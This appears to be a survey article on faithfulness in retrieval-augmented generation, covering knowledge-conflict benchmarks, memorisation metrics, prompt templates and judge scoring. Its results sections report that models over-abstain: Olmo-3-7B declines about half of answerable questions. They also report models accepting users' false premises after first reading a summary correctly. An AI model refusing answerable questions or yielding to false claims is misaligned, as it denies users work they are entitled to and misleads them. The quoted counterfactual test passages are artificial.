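# Making language models rely on supplied context: prompting, decoding and training methods for faithful retrieval-augmented generation

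## What it means for a model to rely on supplied context

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads text fetched from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's files, court decisions or the open web, before it answers a question. Engineers use RAG because the facts a model learns in training stop at a certain date, have gaps and do not include private documents. RAG works only if the answer depends on the fetched text, but sometimes a model receives a passage that contains the answer and still produces what it memorised in training.

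### Fetching passages, then generating from them

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. In its system, a retriever turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers), compares it with the vectors of 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia, and returns the closest few. A language model, called the generator, then takes the question joined to each passage as input and writes the answer. The original system combined the generator's predictions across passages, weighting each by the retriever's score. Most systems today paste several passages into one prompt instead.

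A retrieval-augmented system has two sources of facts. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what the model learned in training and can state without any passage. The context, or passage, is the text supplied with the question. A closed-book answer is the answer the model gives when it receives only the question.

Retrieval-augmented generation is attractive because an engineer can change a system's answers by changing the document collection. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 82 world leadership posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, without retraining the system between runs. With Wikipedia text from 2016, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with text from 2018, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the text and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other.

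The same system still used its memory, however. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. It also combined memory and retrieved text within a single sentence. When it wrote about Hemingway, a passage helped it begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and it could then finish the title from memory.

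### How the model picks each token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the network takes in the passage *c*, the question *x* and the tokens it has already written, *y*, and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

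p(v | c, x, y) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is then added to the input, and the process repeats. Without the passage, the same network gives p(v | x, y), its closed-book prediction.

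Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give an example of how this can go wrong. They supplied LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, with a passage beginning "Argentina won the FIFA World Cups in 1978, 1986 and 2022" and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two". They put this down partly to outdated training data, since most of what LLaMA had read about Argentina's titles predated the third. ("Three" is still the right answer: Argentina lost the 2026 final to Spain, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026).)

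The error can arise even when the passage has a large effect on the model. For illustration, suppose that without the passage the logits are 4 for "Two", 1 for "Three" and 0 for "Four", ignoring all other tokens. Softmax then gives "Two" a probability of 94% and "Three" 5%. With the passage, the logits become 3, 2.5 and 0. The probability of "Three" rises to 37%, but "Two" still has 60%, so greedy decoding outputs "Two" in both cases.

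Recent models seldom fail in such a simple setting. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before a factual question and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 with instructions to answer from the passage alone. The model's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than when the two agreed. The studies differ in passage length, answer format and how believable the false statements were, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that how often a model adopts a short false statement is a poor predictor of how it will use a passage that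 seems implausible given its memory.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Contextual faithfulness means giving the answer that the supplied context supports, and declining to answer when it supports none. Factuality means agreement with the world, regardless of what the context contains. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) likewise divides models' errors into output that departs from verifiable facts and output that contradicts, ignores or adds to the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the second type, in which a summary states that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019.

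That summary is both unfaithful and false, so it doesn't show how faithfulness differs from truth. Suppose someone edits the World Cup passage to add a win for Argentina in 2014. A model that says Argentina has won four titles is then faithful to the passage, even though the true number is three. Answering "three" would be correct but unfaithful. If the passage instead describes Argentina's stadiums and doesn't mention titles, "three" is still true, but the context doesn't support it.

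A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used its context, because the model may have ignored the context and happened to be right. Perez (2026) makes this point about questions on city neighbourhoods in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, and therefore labelled every claim twice, once for its source and once for its correctness.

Progress on one property also does not guarantee progress on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on closed-book questions and on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the closed-book questions (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on the document-based answers (69.0% against 74.2%).

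Which property matters depends on the task, and people often don't say which one they mean. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count this as an error, while a researcher in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). They define an output as a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false under those choices. The reference world is the source document for a summary and the real world for a general factual question. For RAG,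 they have documents override the model's memory, but a designer can choose a different policy.

### The possible cases and what each policy requires

Two conflict policies cover most of what designers want. Under a strict context-only policy, the model answers from the passage or declines. Under a truth-seeking policy, it uses both the passage and its memory to give the answer most likely to be true. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) distinguishes four situations, according to whether memory and passage are each right or wrong. Including passages that don't address the question makes six. In the table, the model's memory is "Three" when right and "Two" when wrong, and the wrong passage is the edited one that supports "Four". Memory also counts as wrong when the model has no stored answer.

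| Memory | Passage | Strict context-only policy | Truth-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "Three" | "Three" |
| Right | Wrong | "Four" | "Three" |
| Right | Silent | Decline | "Three" |
| Wrong | Right | "Three" | "Three" |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Four" | Decline |
| Wrong | Silent | Decline | Decline |

LLaMA's error belongs to the fourth row, where all the policies count "Two" as a failure. This case, called correction, is therefore the least controversial target for improvement. The policies disagree most in the case called resistance, where the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong. Researchers who create such conflicts for tests usually count "Four" as the success, so a high score can mean that the model will repeat false information from a document.

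The policies also differ when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues' 11.8% of correct answers without a supporting passage are a benefit to a truth-seeking system, but a strict one counts them as over-answering, which means answering when the passage is insufficient. (The opposite fault, over-abstention, is declining to answer when the passage is sufficient.) *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by whether the model's memory and the retrieved passages contained the answer. For the 2023 model Llama-2-13B, only memory had the answer in 1,978 of 11,108 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, so a strict policy gives up the answers to 18% of the questions. Where neither source had the answer, the researchers trained the model to reply that it did not know. They marked even the true answer as the worse reply, because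 they reasoned that rewarding it would encourage guessing.

The policy in the truth-seeking column is hard to follow in practice because a model cannot tell which row applies. Sun, Xie and colleagues could place each question because they had reference answers for checking the model's closed-book attempts. A deployed system has none, so it must estimate from its own confidence and the look of the passage whether to trust its memory over the passage. The strict policy is easier to train and check because it requires only a judgement about what the passage supports, but it passes every mistake in the collection on to the user.

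A model can also take a middle course and report the disagreement. In the part of *Task Matters* that imitates ordinary RAG, the model receives two passages that disagree, and the right response is to acknowledge the conflict and discuss both answers.

### When each policy is the right one

Reading a contract is the clearest case for the strict policy. If the question is how much notice a tenant must give under this lease, the lease determines the answer, and a model that gives the usual notice period from memory has answered a different question. The lease cannot be wrong about its own terms, so the rows with a wrong passage do not apply. *Thomson* (2026) describes a similar test question, in which the model receives a legal document about a budget provision on medical marijuana and must report what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded. Graders check that the answer identifies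 the conclusion and that every legal statement in it traces to the document. The question comes from a benchmark whose prompts state the policy explicitly, and one instruction in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

For private records and recent events, the reason to rely on the passage is that the model has no better information in memory. A hospital's file on a patient or last week's price list can contain errors, but the model's memory is likely to be out of date on anything that changed after training. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) adopt the strict policy in full, requiring every claim to derive from the documents and the model to refuse if they are insufficient. They acknowledge in a footnote that many applications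 expect the model to use its own knowledge as well.

Open web search is such an application, because anyone can publish a page, retrieval often returns off-topic text, and the user wants to know what is true. A strictly obedient model repeats whatever it retrieves, including text planted to mislead it. But telling a model to seek the truth does not guarantee that it will. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, yet its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge to 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it.

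The designer therefore has to choose a policy and tell the model which one applies. The wording of that instruction matters a great deal. Jeripity Venkata showed models the same false sentences under two instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentences 100% of the time when told to use only the document and 7.6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 still followed them 70.8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

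### Where the methods act

Prompting changes the model's input text and is the only one of the four approaches that needs nothing more than an ordinary chat interface. Decoding methods leave the network unchanged and alter the logits or probabilities before the next token is chosen. In the invented example above, the context makes "Three" more likely, and a decoding method would try to make it likely enough to be chosen. Internal methods alter the network's activity while it computes the logits, for instance by weakening components that carry memorised facts, so they require access to the model's internals. Training changes the weights, so the new behaviour persists without any special step at the time of use.

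Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) note in *SFAD* that decoding methods which compare predictions with and without the passage run the model twice for each token, doubling the computation for every answer, while reinforcement learning requires heavy computation in advance. All four methods can also make a model rely too heavily on the passage. In *Task Matters*, repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more, which improved their answers on context-only tasks but worsened them on tasks that required memory. Some methods therefore try to choose between memory and the passage case by case, but it is hard to tell which row of the table a case belongs to.

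## Measuring whether a model follows its context

A correct reply may come from the passage or from the model's memory, so a tester has to make the two support different answers. The most common way is to edit the passage to support a false answer and see whether the model gives that answer or the original one.

### Swapping the answer in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) describe a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. In one example, the question is whom the US fought in World War I. The original passage says the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the edited copy replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that answers "Taiwan" has followed the passage, while one that answers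 "Germany" has almost certainly used its memory. Researchers often call the altered version of Natural Questions NQ-Swap.

A baseline measurement takes four steps:

1. Ask each question without a passage, and keep the questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask those questions with the ordinary passage, to check that the model still answers correctly when nothing conflicts.
3. Replace the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, and ask again.
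4. Sort the replies to the edited passages into new answers, old answers, other answers and refusals.

The first step ensures that the model has a memorised answer for the passage to contradict. Longpre and colleagues skipped it and kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, which a model can do without having memorised the answer. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a safer filter, keeping only questions that the model could answer without a passage.

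Automatic edits also produce some bad test items. Longpre and colleagues had people mark the answer in a sample of passages. The readers marked the expected answer in 91% of ordinary passages but only 82% of edited ones. Even a careful reader would therefore fall well short of a perfect score on the edited set.

The choice of replacement also affects the results. Longpre and colleagues usually replaced the original answer with another of the same type, chosen at random. When they instead replaced a number or date with a name or place, the model kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. A test with absurd replacements therefore measures something different from a test with plausible ones. As a control, they also replaced answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The two names didn't conflict, but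 the model still gave some third answer in at least 15% of cases. These rates are out of date because they come from T5, an older model trained for the task, but the control is still an easy way to measure how much the editing alone disturbs a model.

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarised the replies in one number, the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. A model that always follows the passage scores 0, and one that always answers from memory scores 1. The formula leaves out replies that match neither answer. The invented results below, each for 100 questions, show why this omission matters.

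| | New answer | Old answer | Other answer | Declined | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20/80 = 25% |
| Model B | 15 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 5/20 = 25% |
| Model A, new prompt | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10/70 = 14% |

Models A and B have the same ratio, although A followed the passage four times as often. The new prompt cuts A's ratio almost by half because ten memorised answers have become refusals, but A gives no more answers from the passage than before. The ratio is also less certain than a sample of 100 suggests, because it is calculated from only 80 replies for A and 20 for B. The 95% margins of error are about 9 points either way for A and 19 for B. A tester should therefore report all four counts beside the ratio.

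The omitted replies, which match neither answer, can be a large share of the total. The T5 model that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time and gave the old one at most 20% of the time.

A model can also have a low ratio because it never knew the original answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that this may be true of some of the questions with the lowest ratios. The model cannot give an answer it does not know, so it looks faithful even though it had no prior knowledge to override. The closed-book filter in step 1 removes most of these questions.

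The ratio depends on the set-up as well as the model. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that it fell as the number of retrieved passages rose, and that it stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a reader trained with several passages at once. The effect of model size has differed between studies. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model to at least 50% for the largest, on questions from or similar to the training set. Zhou and colleagues prompted their models instead of training them and found that larger models were more likely to drop a memorised answer. A ratio measured with someone else's prompt and retriever is therefore a poor predictor of the ratio in one's own system.

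### Passages that are silent or contradict each other

Every swapped passage contains an answer, so a swap test can't show whether a model declines to answer when the passage doesn't contain one. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests this case and two others with 4,900 questions.

For the unanswerable task, a language model rewrote passages from ten existing datasets to remove the evidence for the answer. One question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009. The passage gives those figures only for 2015, so the correct answer is "unknown".

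The inconsistent task joins an original passage to an edited one. In one example, the first passage calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and the second calls it William Shakespeare, so the model should answer "conflict". Because such examples are hard to build, three paid annotators checked each one, and Ming and colleagues kept those that a majority approved.

The counterfactual task takes multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and adds several paragraphs of invented evidence. In one example, the paragraphs describe wood as magnetic, and the model must choose magnetism as the reason a branch floats. These passages are longer and more coherent than those made by swapping one name, but they also contradict much better-known facts.

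These scores come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but when given a false passage, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People reached 95% on a subset. Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, almost never declined to answer when the passage made the question unanswerable, scoring 7.4% on those passages even though it scored 75.8% on the original ones.

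Ming and colleagues told the models in advance to reply "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate, so the scores on those two tasks reflect how well a model spots a problem it has been told to look for. Adding the "conflict" instruction to questions with ordinary passages also lowered average accuracy, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Anyone who tests a new instruction on difficult passages needs to test it on ordinary ones too.

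### The same question with and without the evidence

If a model answers one set of questions and declines another, the reason may be a difference between the questions, such as more obscure subjects in the unanswerable set. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, removed this ambiguity with PFaithBench. Each of its 3,344 examples pairs a question with one passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that doesn't. For the question of when Massachusetts first required children to attend school, the sufficient passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one stops after "compulsory education".

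For the 1,000 examples that need facts from several passages, Zhang and colleagues replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. Another 762 examples come from SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia passages. The remaining 1,582 use 791 questions from ConFiQA, which supplies both a true and a counterfactual passage for each. For SQuAD and ConFiQA, a language model removed the evidence or made it vaguer, and two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and rejected more than a fifth of them.

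The instructions told every model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Another language model then labelled each reply as correct, wrong or declined by comparing it with a reference answer. Five measures follow from those labels:

| Measure | Share of questions on which the model |
|---|---|
| Over-answering | gives any answer with the insufficient passage |
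| Over-abstention | declines with the sufficient passage |
| Leakage | gives the reference answer with the insufficient passage |
| Decision accuracy | answers with the sufficient passage and declines with the insufficient one |
| Strict accuracy | does the same, and its answer is correct |

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ran twelve of them both with and without "thinking", a built-in mode in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers, for a total of 39 configurations. The table shows selected results, in percent, averaged over the benchmark's four parts.

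| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 49.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9 | 18.1 | 55.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

By these averages, 34 of the 39 configurations over-answered more than they over-abstained (Zhang and colleagues report 35 in their text). Olmo-3-7B is the clearest exception, but it declined almost half the questions that its passage answered, so its low rate of over-answering does not show that it can distinguish passages that contain the answer from those that don't.

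Thinking raised the over-answering rate by 15 to 36 points in ten of the twelve models. The rate barely changed for Qwen3.5-2B and fell sharply for Qwen3.5-9B, which with thinking had the highest strict accuracy of all 39 configurations. Neither size nor model generation explains this exception, since the rate for the larger Qwen3.5-27B rose from 30.4% to 53.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models over-answer because reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers and treats a refusal as a mistake. That explanation fits their training experiments, in which more examples with answers led to more over-answering, but it doesn't account for the 9B model.

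The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between built-in thinking and reasoning on request, and doesn't show what happens with no reasoning at all. Ming and colleagues found that the 2024 models handled unanswerable passages better when the prompt asked them to explain their answers step by step. Whether reasoning helps a model decline to answer seems to depend on how the model learned to reason, so a tester should measure both modes.

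Zhang and colleagues link over-answering to memory, but their averages by model family suggest that memory is only part of the cause. Across the Qwen3.5 models, thinking raised over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6% while leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9%, so most of the unsupported answers didn't match the reference answer. Leakage understates the role of memory because it misses memorised answers that are wrong and, in the counterfactual part, memorised answers that are true, since the reference answer there is false. Even so, many of the unsupported answers are probably guesses or misreadings, which a method that only suppresses memory would not remove.

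The ConFiQA questions show the effect of a conflict more directly, because the question stays the same while the passage changes from true to false. Qwen3.6-27B without thinking gave the supported answer 88.4% of the time with the true passage and 47.4% with the false one. Refusals rose only from 6.6% to 12.9%, so they account for little of the drop. No configuration exceeded 54.2% on the false passages. The labels don't separate memorised answers from other wrong ones, so they can't be used to calculate a memorisation ratio.

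Strict accuracy can't exceed the lower of a model's two separate scores, so a low value doesn't by itself prove that the model has trouble switching between answering and declining. On the SQuAD questions, Qwen3.6-27B without thinking answered correctly 94.4% of the time with the sufficient passage and declined 73.8% of the time with the insufficient one. If the two outcomes were independent, it would get both right on 69.6% of questions, and the measured figure was 69.4%. The main benefit of pairing is that it holds the question constant.

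### How scoring goes wrong

All of these measures depend on deciding what a reply means. The strictest rule, exact match, requires the reply to equal the expected answer after minor clean-up of punctuation and common words. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the replies to ordinary swaps that this rule had classed as "other". A fifth were variants of the old or new answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Another eighth were different answers that the passage also supported.

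The alternative is containment, which counts a reply as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in it. The same change to a prompt can raise the exact-match score and lower the containment score. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 swapped passages from Natural Questions with a plain prompt, and 59.0% of its replies contained the new answer, but only 6.2% matched it exactly. When they added as many as 16 worked examples based on ordinary passages, the share of replies containing the new answer fell to 43.3%, and the share containing the old one rose from 32.1% to 49.4%. Exact matches nevertheless rose to 35.1%, which on its own would look like a large gain in faithfulness. The examples most likely taught the model to reply briefly but also encouraged it to use its memory.

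Containment fails when a reply mentions an answer in order to reject it. "The passage names Taiwan, but the US fought Germany" contains both answers, so a simple script would count it once for the passage and once for memory. FaithEval's scoring has the same weakness, because it accepts any response that mentions the expected answer. Scripts can also miss refusals, since a model may write "the text does not specify" when the script checks for "unknown". Ming and colleagues compared a strict list of accepted phrases with a longer one and found differences of less than one point for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, those models had been told the exact word to use, and refusals will vary more without that instruction.

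A language model acting as judge can handle these cases if its instructions specify how to score them. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to look only at the final conclusion. If a model considered an answer in its reasoning and then abandoned it, the response counted as a refusal, while a guess that followed a disclaimer counted as an answer. They also told the judge to accept the reference answer even when it was false in the real world. Without that rule, a judge might rely on its own memory and mark a faithful reply to a counterfactual passage wrong. The judge did not see the passage, though, so it could check only whether the final answer matched the reference, not whether the reasoning came from the passage.

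For longer replies, the judge also needs the context. A prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives the judge the question, the context and the answer, and has it return "FAIL" if the answer contradicts the context or adds information not in it. The paper reports that letting the judge reason first improved overall accuracy but could reduce the share of hallucinations caught at the decision thresholds that matter most, so reasoning is not a safe default.

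### Checking long answers

A report or summary may contain dozens of statements, some from the document and others from the model's memory. FACTS Grounding tests such answers on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models first disqualify any response that does not do what the user asked, because otherwise a model could score well by writing one easily supported sentence (Google DeepMind, 2024). They then decide whether the document supports the whole response. The original version averaged the verdicts of three models from different companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which limits the influence of any one judge's bias.

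Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second version of the test. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues measured 69.6% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Grok 4 on the same version, each with a margin of error of about two points. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%. These figures are a year old, and newer models still need to be tested.

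The second version uses different judges, so its scores are not comparable with those from the first. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% on the first version, about 14 points above that model's later score. A single unsupported claim fails a whole response, so a model can score 74% even if far fewer than a quarter of its claims lack support. For example, if each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a response with 15 claims would pass 74% of the time.

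Checking each claim separately gives more detail. Perez, whose models answered questions about city neighbourhoods from a short data summary, split every answer into the smallest checkable statements. Each statement then received one of four labels. In an invented answer about Paris, for example, "8,440 residents" is correct and comes from the summary, while "over 90 restaurants" misreads the summary, which lists 79. The neighbourhood's name, the Marais, is correct but comes from memory, and "three metro stations" has no support at all. A tester can use the same labels to score a system under a strict context-only policy, which rejects both the name and the stations, or under a truth-seeking policy, which accepts the name.

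Labelling by hand is slow, so Perez used Claude Fable 5.1 as a judge and compared it with a human annotator on 2,203 claims. They chose the same label 85.0% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.685 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Many disagreements concerned general remarks such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which the human labelled as an inference from the summary and the judge labelled as outside knowledge. The judge gave the harsher label in 65% of disagreements. The error rates it assigned to the different models still correlated at 0.96 with the human's, so such a judge is better at ranking models than at measuring how often each one makes errors.

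Accurate reading also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to the text under pressure. Perez ended each conversation with a question that contained a false premise. Llama-3.1-8B stated twice that the Chicago summary listed no supermarket, but in eight of ten runs it then accepted the user's claim that there were supermarkets nearby. Repeating the runs was important because changing only the random seed could change the answer. When the user claimed that hardly anyone lived in Hanoi's Old Quarter, Qwen3-14B with thinking firmly rejected the claim in two of ten runs and fully accepted it in another.

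## Wording the prompt so that the model answers from the passage

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared several prompt wordings on the same edited passages. The models they used are long out of date, but their templates are still a useful starting point, and other researchers have since retested one of them.

### Four ways to ask the same question

One test passage describes the Super Bowl LI halftime show, which Lady Gaga headlined. The edited version names Bosco as the headliner. The table shows how each template presents the passage and what GPT-3.5 answered.

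| Template | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | [passage] Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? A: | Lady Gaga |
| Attributed | [passage] Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 based on the given text? A: | Lady Gaga |
| Instructed | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. [passage] Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? A: | Lady Gaga |
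| Opinion-based | Bob said, "[passage]" Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? A: | Bosco |

The opinion-based template rests on an analogy with people, who can often answer a factual question from memory but have to listen to a speaker to learn that speaker's opinion. A model's training data likewise covers who performed at the Super Bowl but not what Bob thinks, so the question about Bob should have no strong closed-book answer to compete with the passage. The template also removes the contradiction between the passage and what the model learned in training, since Bob can believe something false. If Bob never mentions the subject, "I don't know" is the natural reply. Zhou and colleagues measured only the template's effect on answers, so this explanation remains untested.

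### Demonstrations with false passages

A demonstration is a worked example placed in the prompt before the real question. Zhou and colleagues also tried counterfactual demonstrations, in which the example's passage contains a false answer and the example's reply repeats it. They chose the examples in three steps:

1. Use a sentence encoder to turn the test item, and every item in a training set of edited passages, into vectors.
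2. Rank the training items by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Put the most similar items in the prompt, up to 16 or as many as fit.

The table gives GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio on edited Natural Questions passages, in percent.

| Template | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
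| Attributed | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 |
| Instructed | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| Opinion-based | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Opinion-based and instructed | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

Without demonstrations, the best wording cut the ratio from 35.2% to 9.1% and raised the share of replies containing the passage's answer from 59.0% to 79.1%. Demonstrations had large effects, some helpful and some harmful. Ordinary ones made results worse under every template, not just the plain prompt described earlier, possibly because the model could answer those examples without reading their passages. Counterfactual ones lowered the ratio to 7.0% even with the base template, and the combined wording lowered it only four more points, to 3.0%.

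The 3.0% probably overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere, because the same procedure produced the demonstrations and the test passages. GPT-3.5 may have learned the name-swapping pattern from the examples. The gains were also smaller on a second task, identifying the relationship between two people or things in a text. Combining everything lowered the ratio from 22.5% to 11.6%, but the attributed template alone raised it slightly, to 24.6%.

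The methods lower accuracy only slightly or not at all on ordinary passages. Without demonstrations, 92.1% of replies contained the right answer with the base template and 90.5% with the combined template. With counterfactual demonstrations and the combined template, 92.7% did.

### Effects on declining to answer

To test abstention, Zhou and colleagues used 113 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with several retrieved documents. For 50 of them, the documents didn't contain the answer. Every question included "I don't know" as an option, yet GPT-3.5 with the base template chose it for only 30.6% of the unanswerable questions. The figure rose to 65.3% with the attributed template, 81.6% with the instructed one, 83.3% with the opinion-based one and 87.8% with the last two combined. GPT-3.5 answered every answerable question correctly with all of these templates. Each unanswerable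 question accounts for about two percentage points, so the opinion-based and instructed templates differ by a single question.

A program chose the instruction in this test by having a language model propose candidates and keeping the one that scored best. The winning instruction, "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs", hardly describes the task and doesn't mention declining to answer. A prompt writer can learn little from its success about which words mattered.

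A prompt can make a model decline more often without making it better at judging when to decline, as happened with Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller model. With the combined template, it answered 88.7% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 36.7% of the unanswerable ones. With three demonstrations added, it declined 91.8% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 43.5% of the answerable ones. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 65.8% to 64.9%.

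### The narrator on later models

In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) retested the opinion-based template on GPT-4o. They built 331 questions from Singapore government information on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they deleted the entry that held the answer and gave the model the five most similar remaining entries, so the right response was always to decline.

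GPT-4o declined 38.4% of the time with the opinion-based prompt and 40.2% with a basic prompt that included instructions to cite sources and indicate when it found nothing relevant. A strict prompt, with instructions to rely only on the context and otherwise abstain, raised the rate to 60.7%. When the model received the whole collection apart from the deleted entry, the rates fell to 32.0% with the opinion-based prompt, 26.6% with the basic one and 49.2% with the strict one. The narrator added little to a prompt that already offered a way to decline, and a direct instruction worked better. Even with the strict prompt, GPT-4o gave answers that the context didn't support to 39% of the questions, and only a third of those answers were even partly correct. The narrator might still help with conflicts, which the test didn't include.

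Attributing the passage to Bob but leaving "in Bob's opinion" out of the question could make a model more likely to doubt the passage. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 different ways and analysed the responses of 16 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. The models accepted a claim less often than average when it appeared as someone's belief, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London", and more often when it came as a command beginning "Remember that" or with an appeal to an authority such as an almanac. The questions always asked about the fact itself and never about the brother's opinion, so doubting him was reasonable. The experiment used single sentences and didn't test Zhou and colleagues' template, so whether the template has this problem still needs to be checked.

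### Changing only the instruction

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested how eight model configurations handled the same false statement in different settings. The configurations came from six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of which ran both with and without thinking. Half of the 200 questions concerned very well-known subjects and half concerned obscure ones. There were three settings:

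- **Conversation:** The chat already contained the model's closed-book answer, and the user then reported a source that disagreed.
- **Document only:** The model had to answer from the document alone.
- **Own knowledge:** The model saw the same document but had to answer from memory, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

In the document-only setting, the configurations gave the document's false answer 95.0% to 99.0% of the time, with an average of 97.8%. None of them gave the true answer. The remaining replies hedged or gave a third answer.

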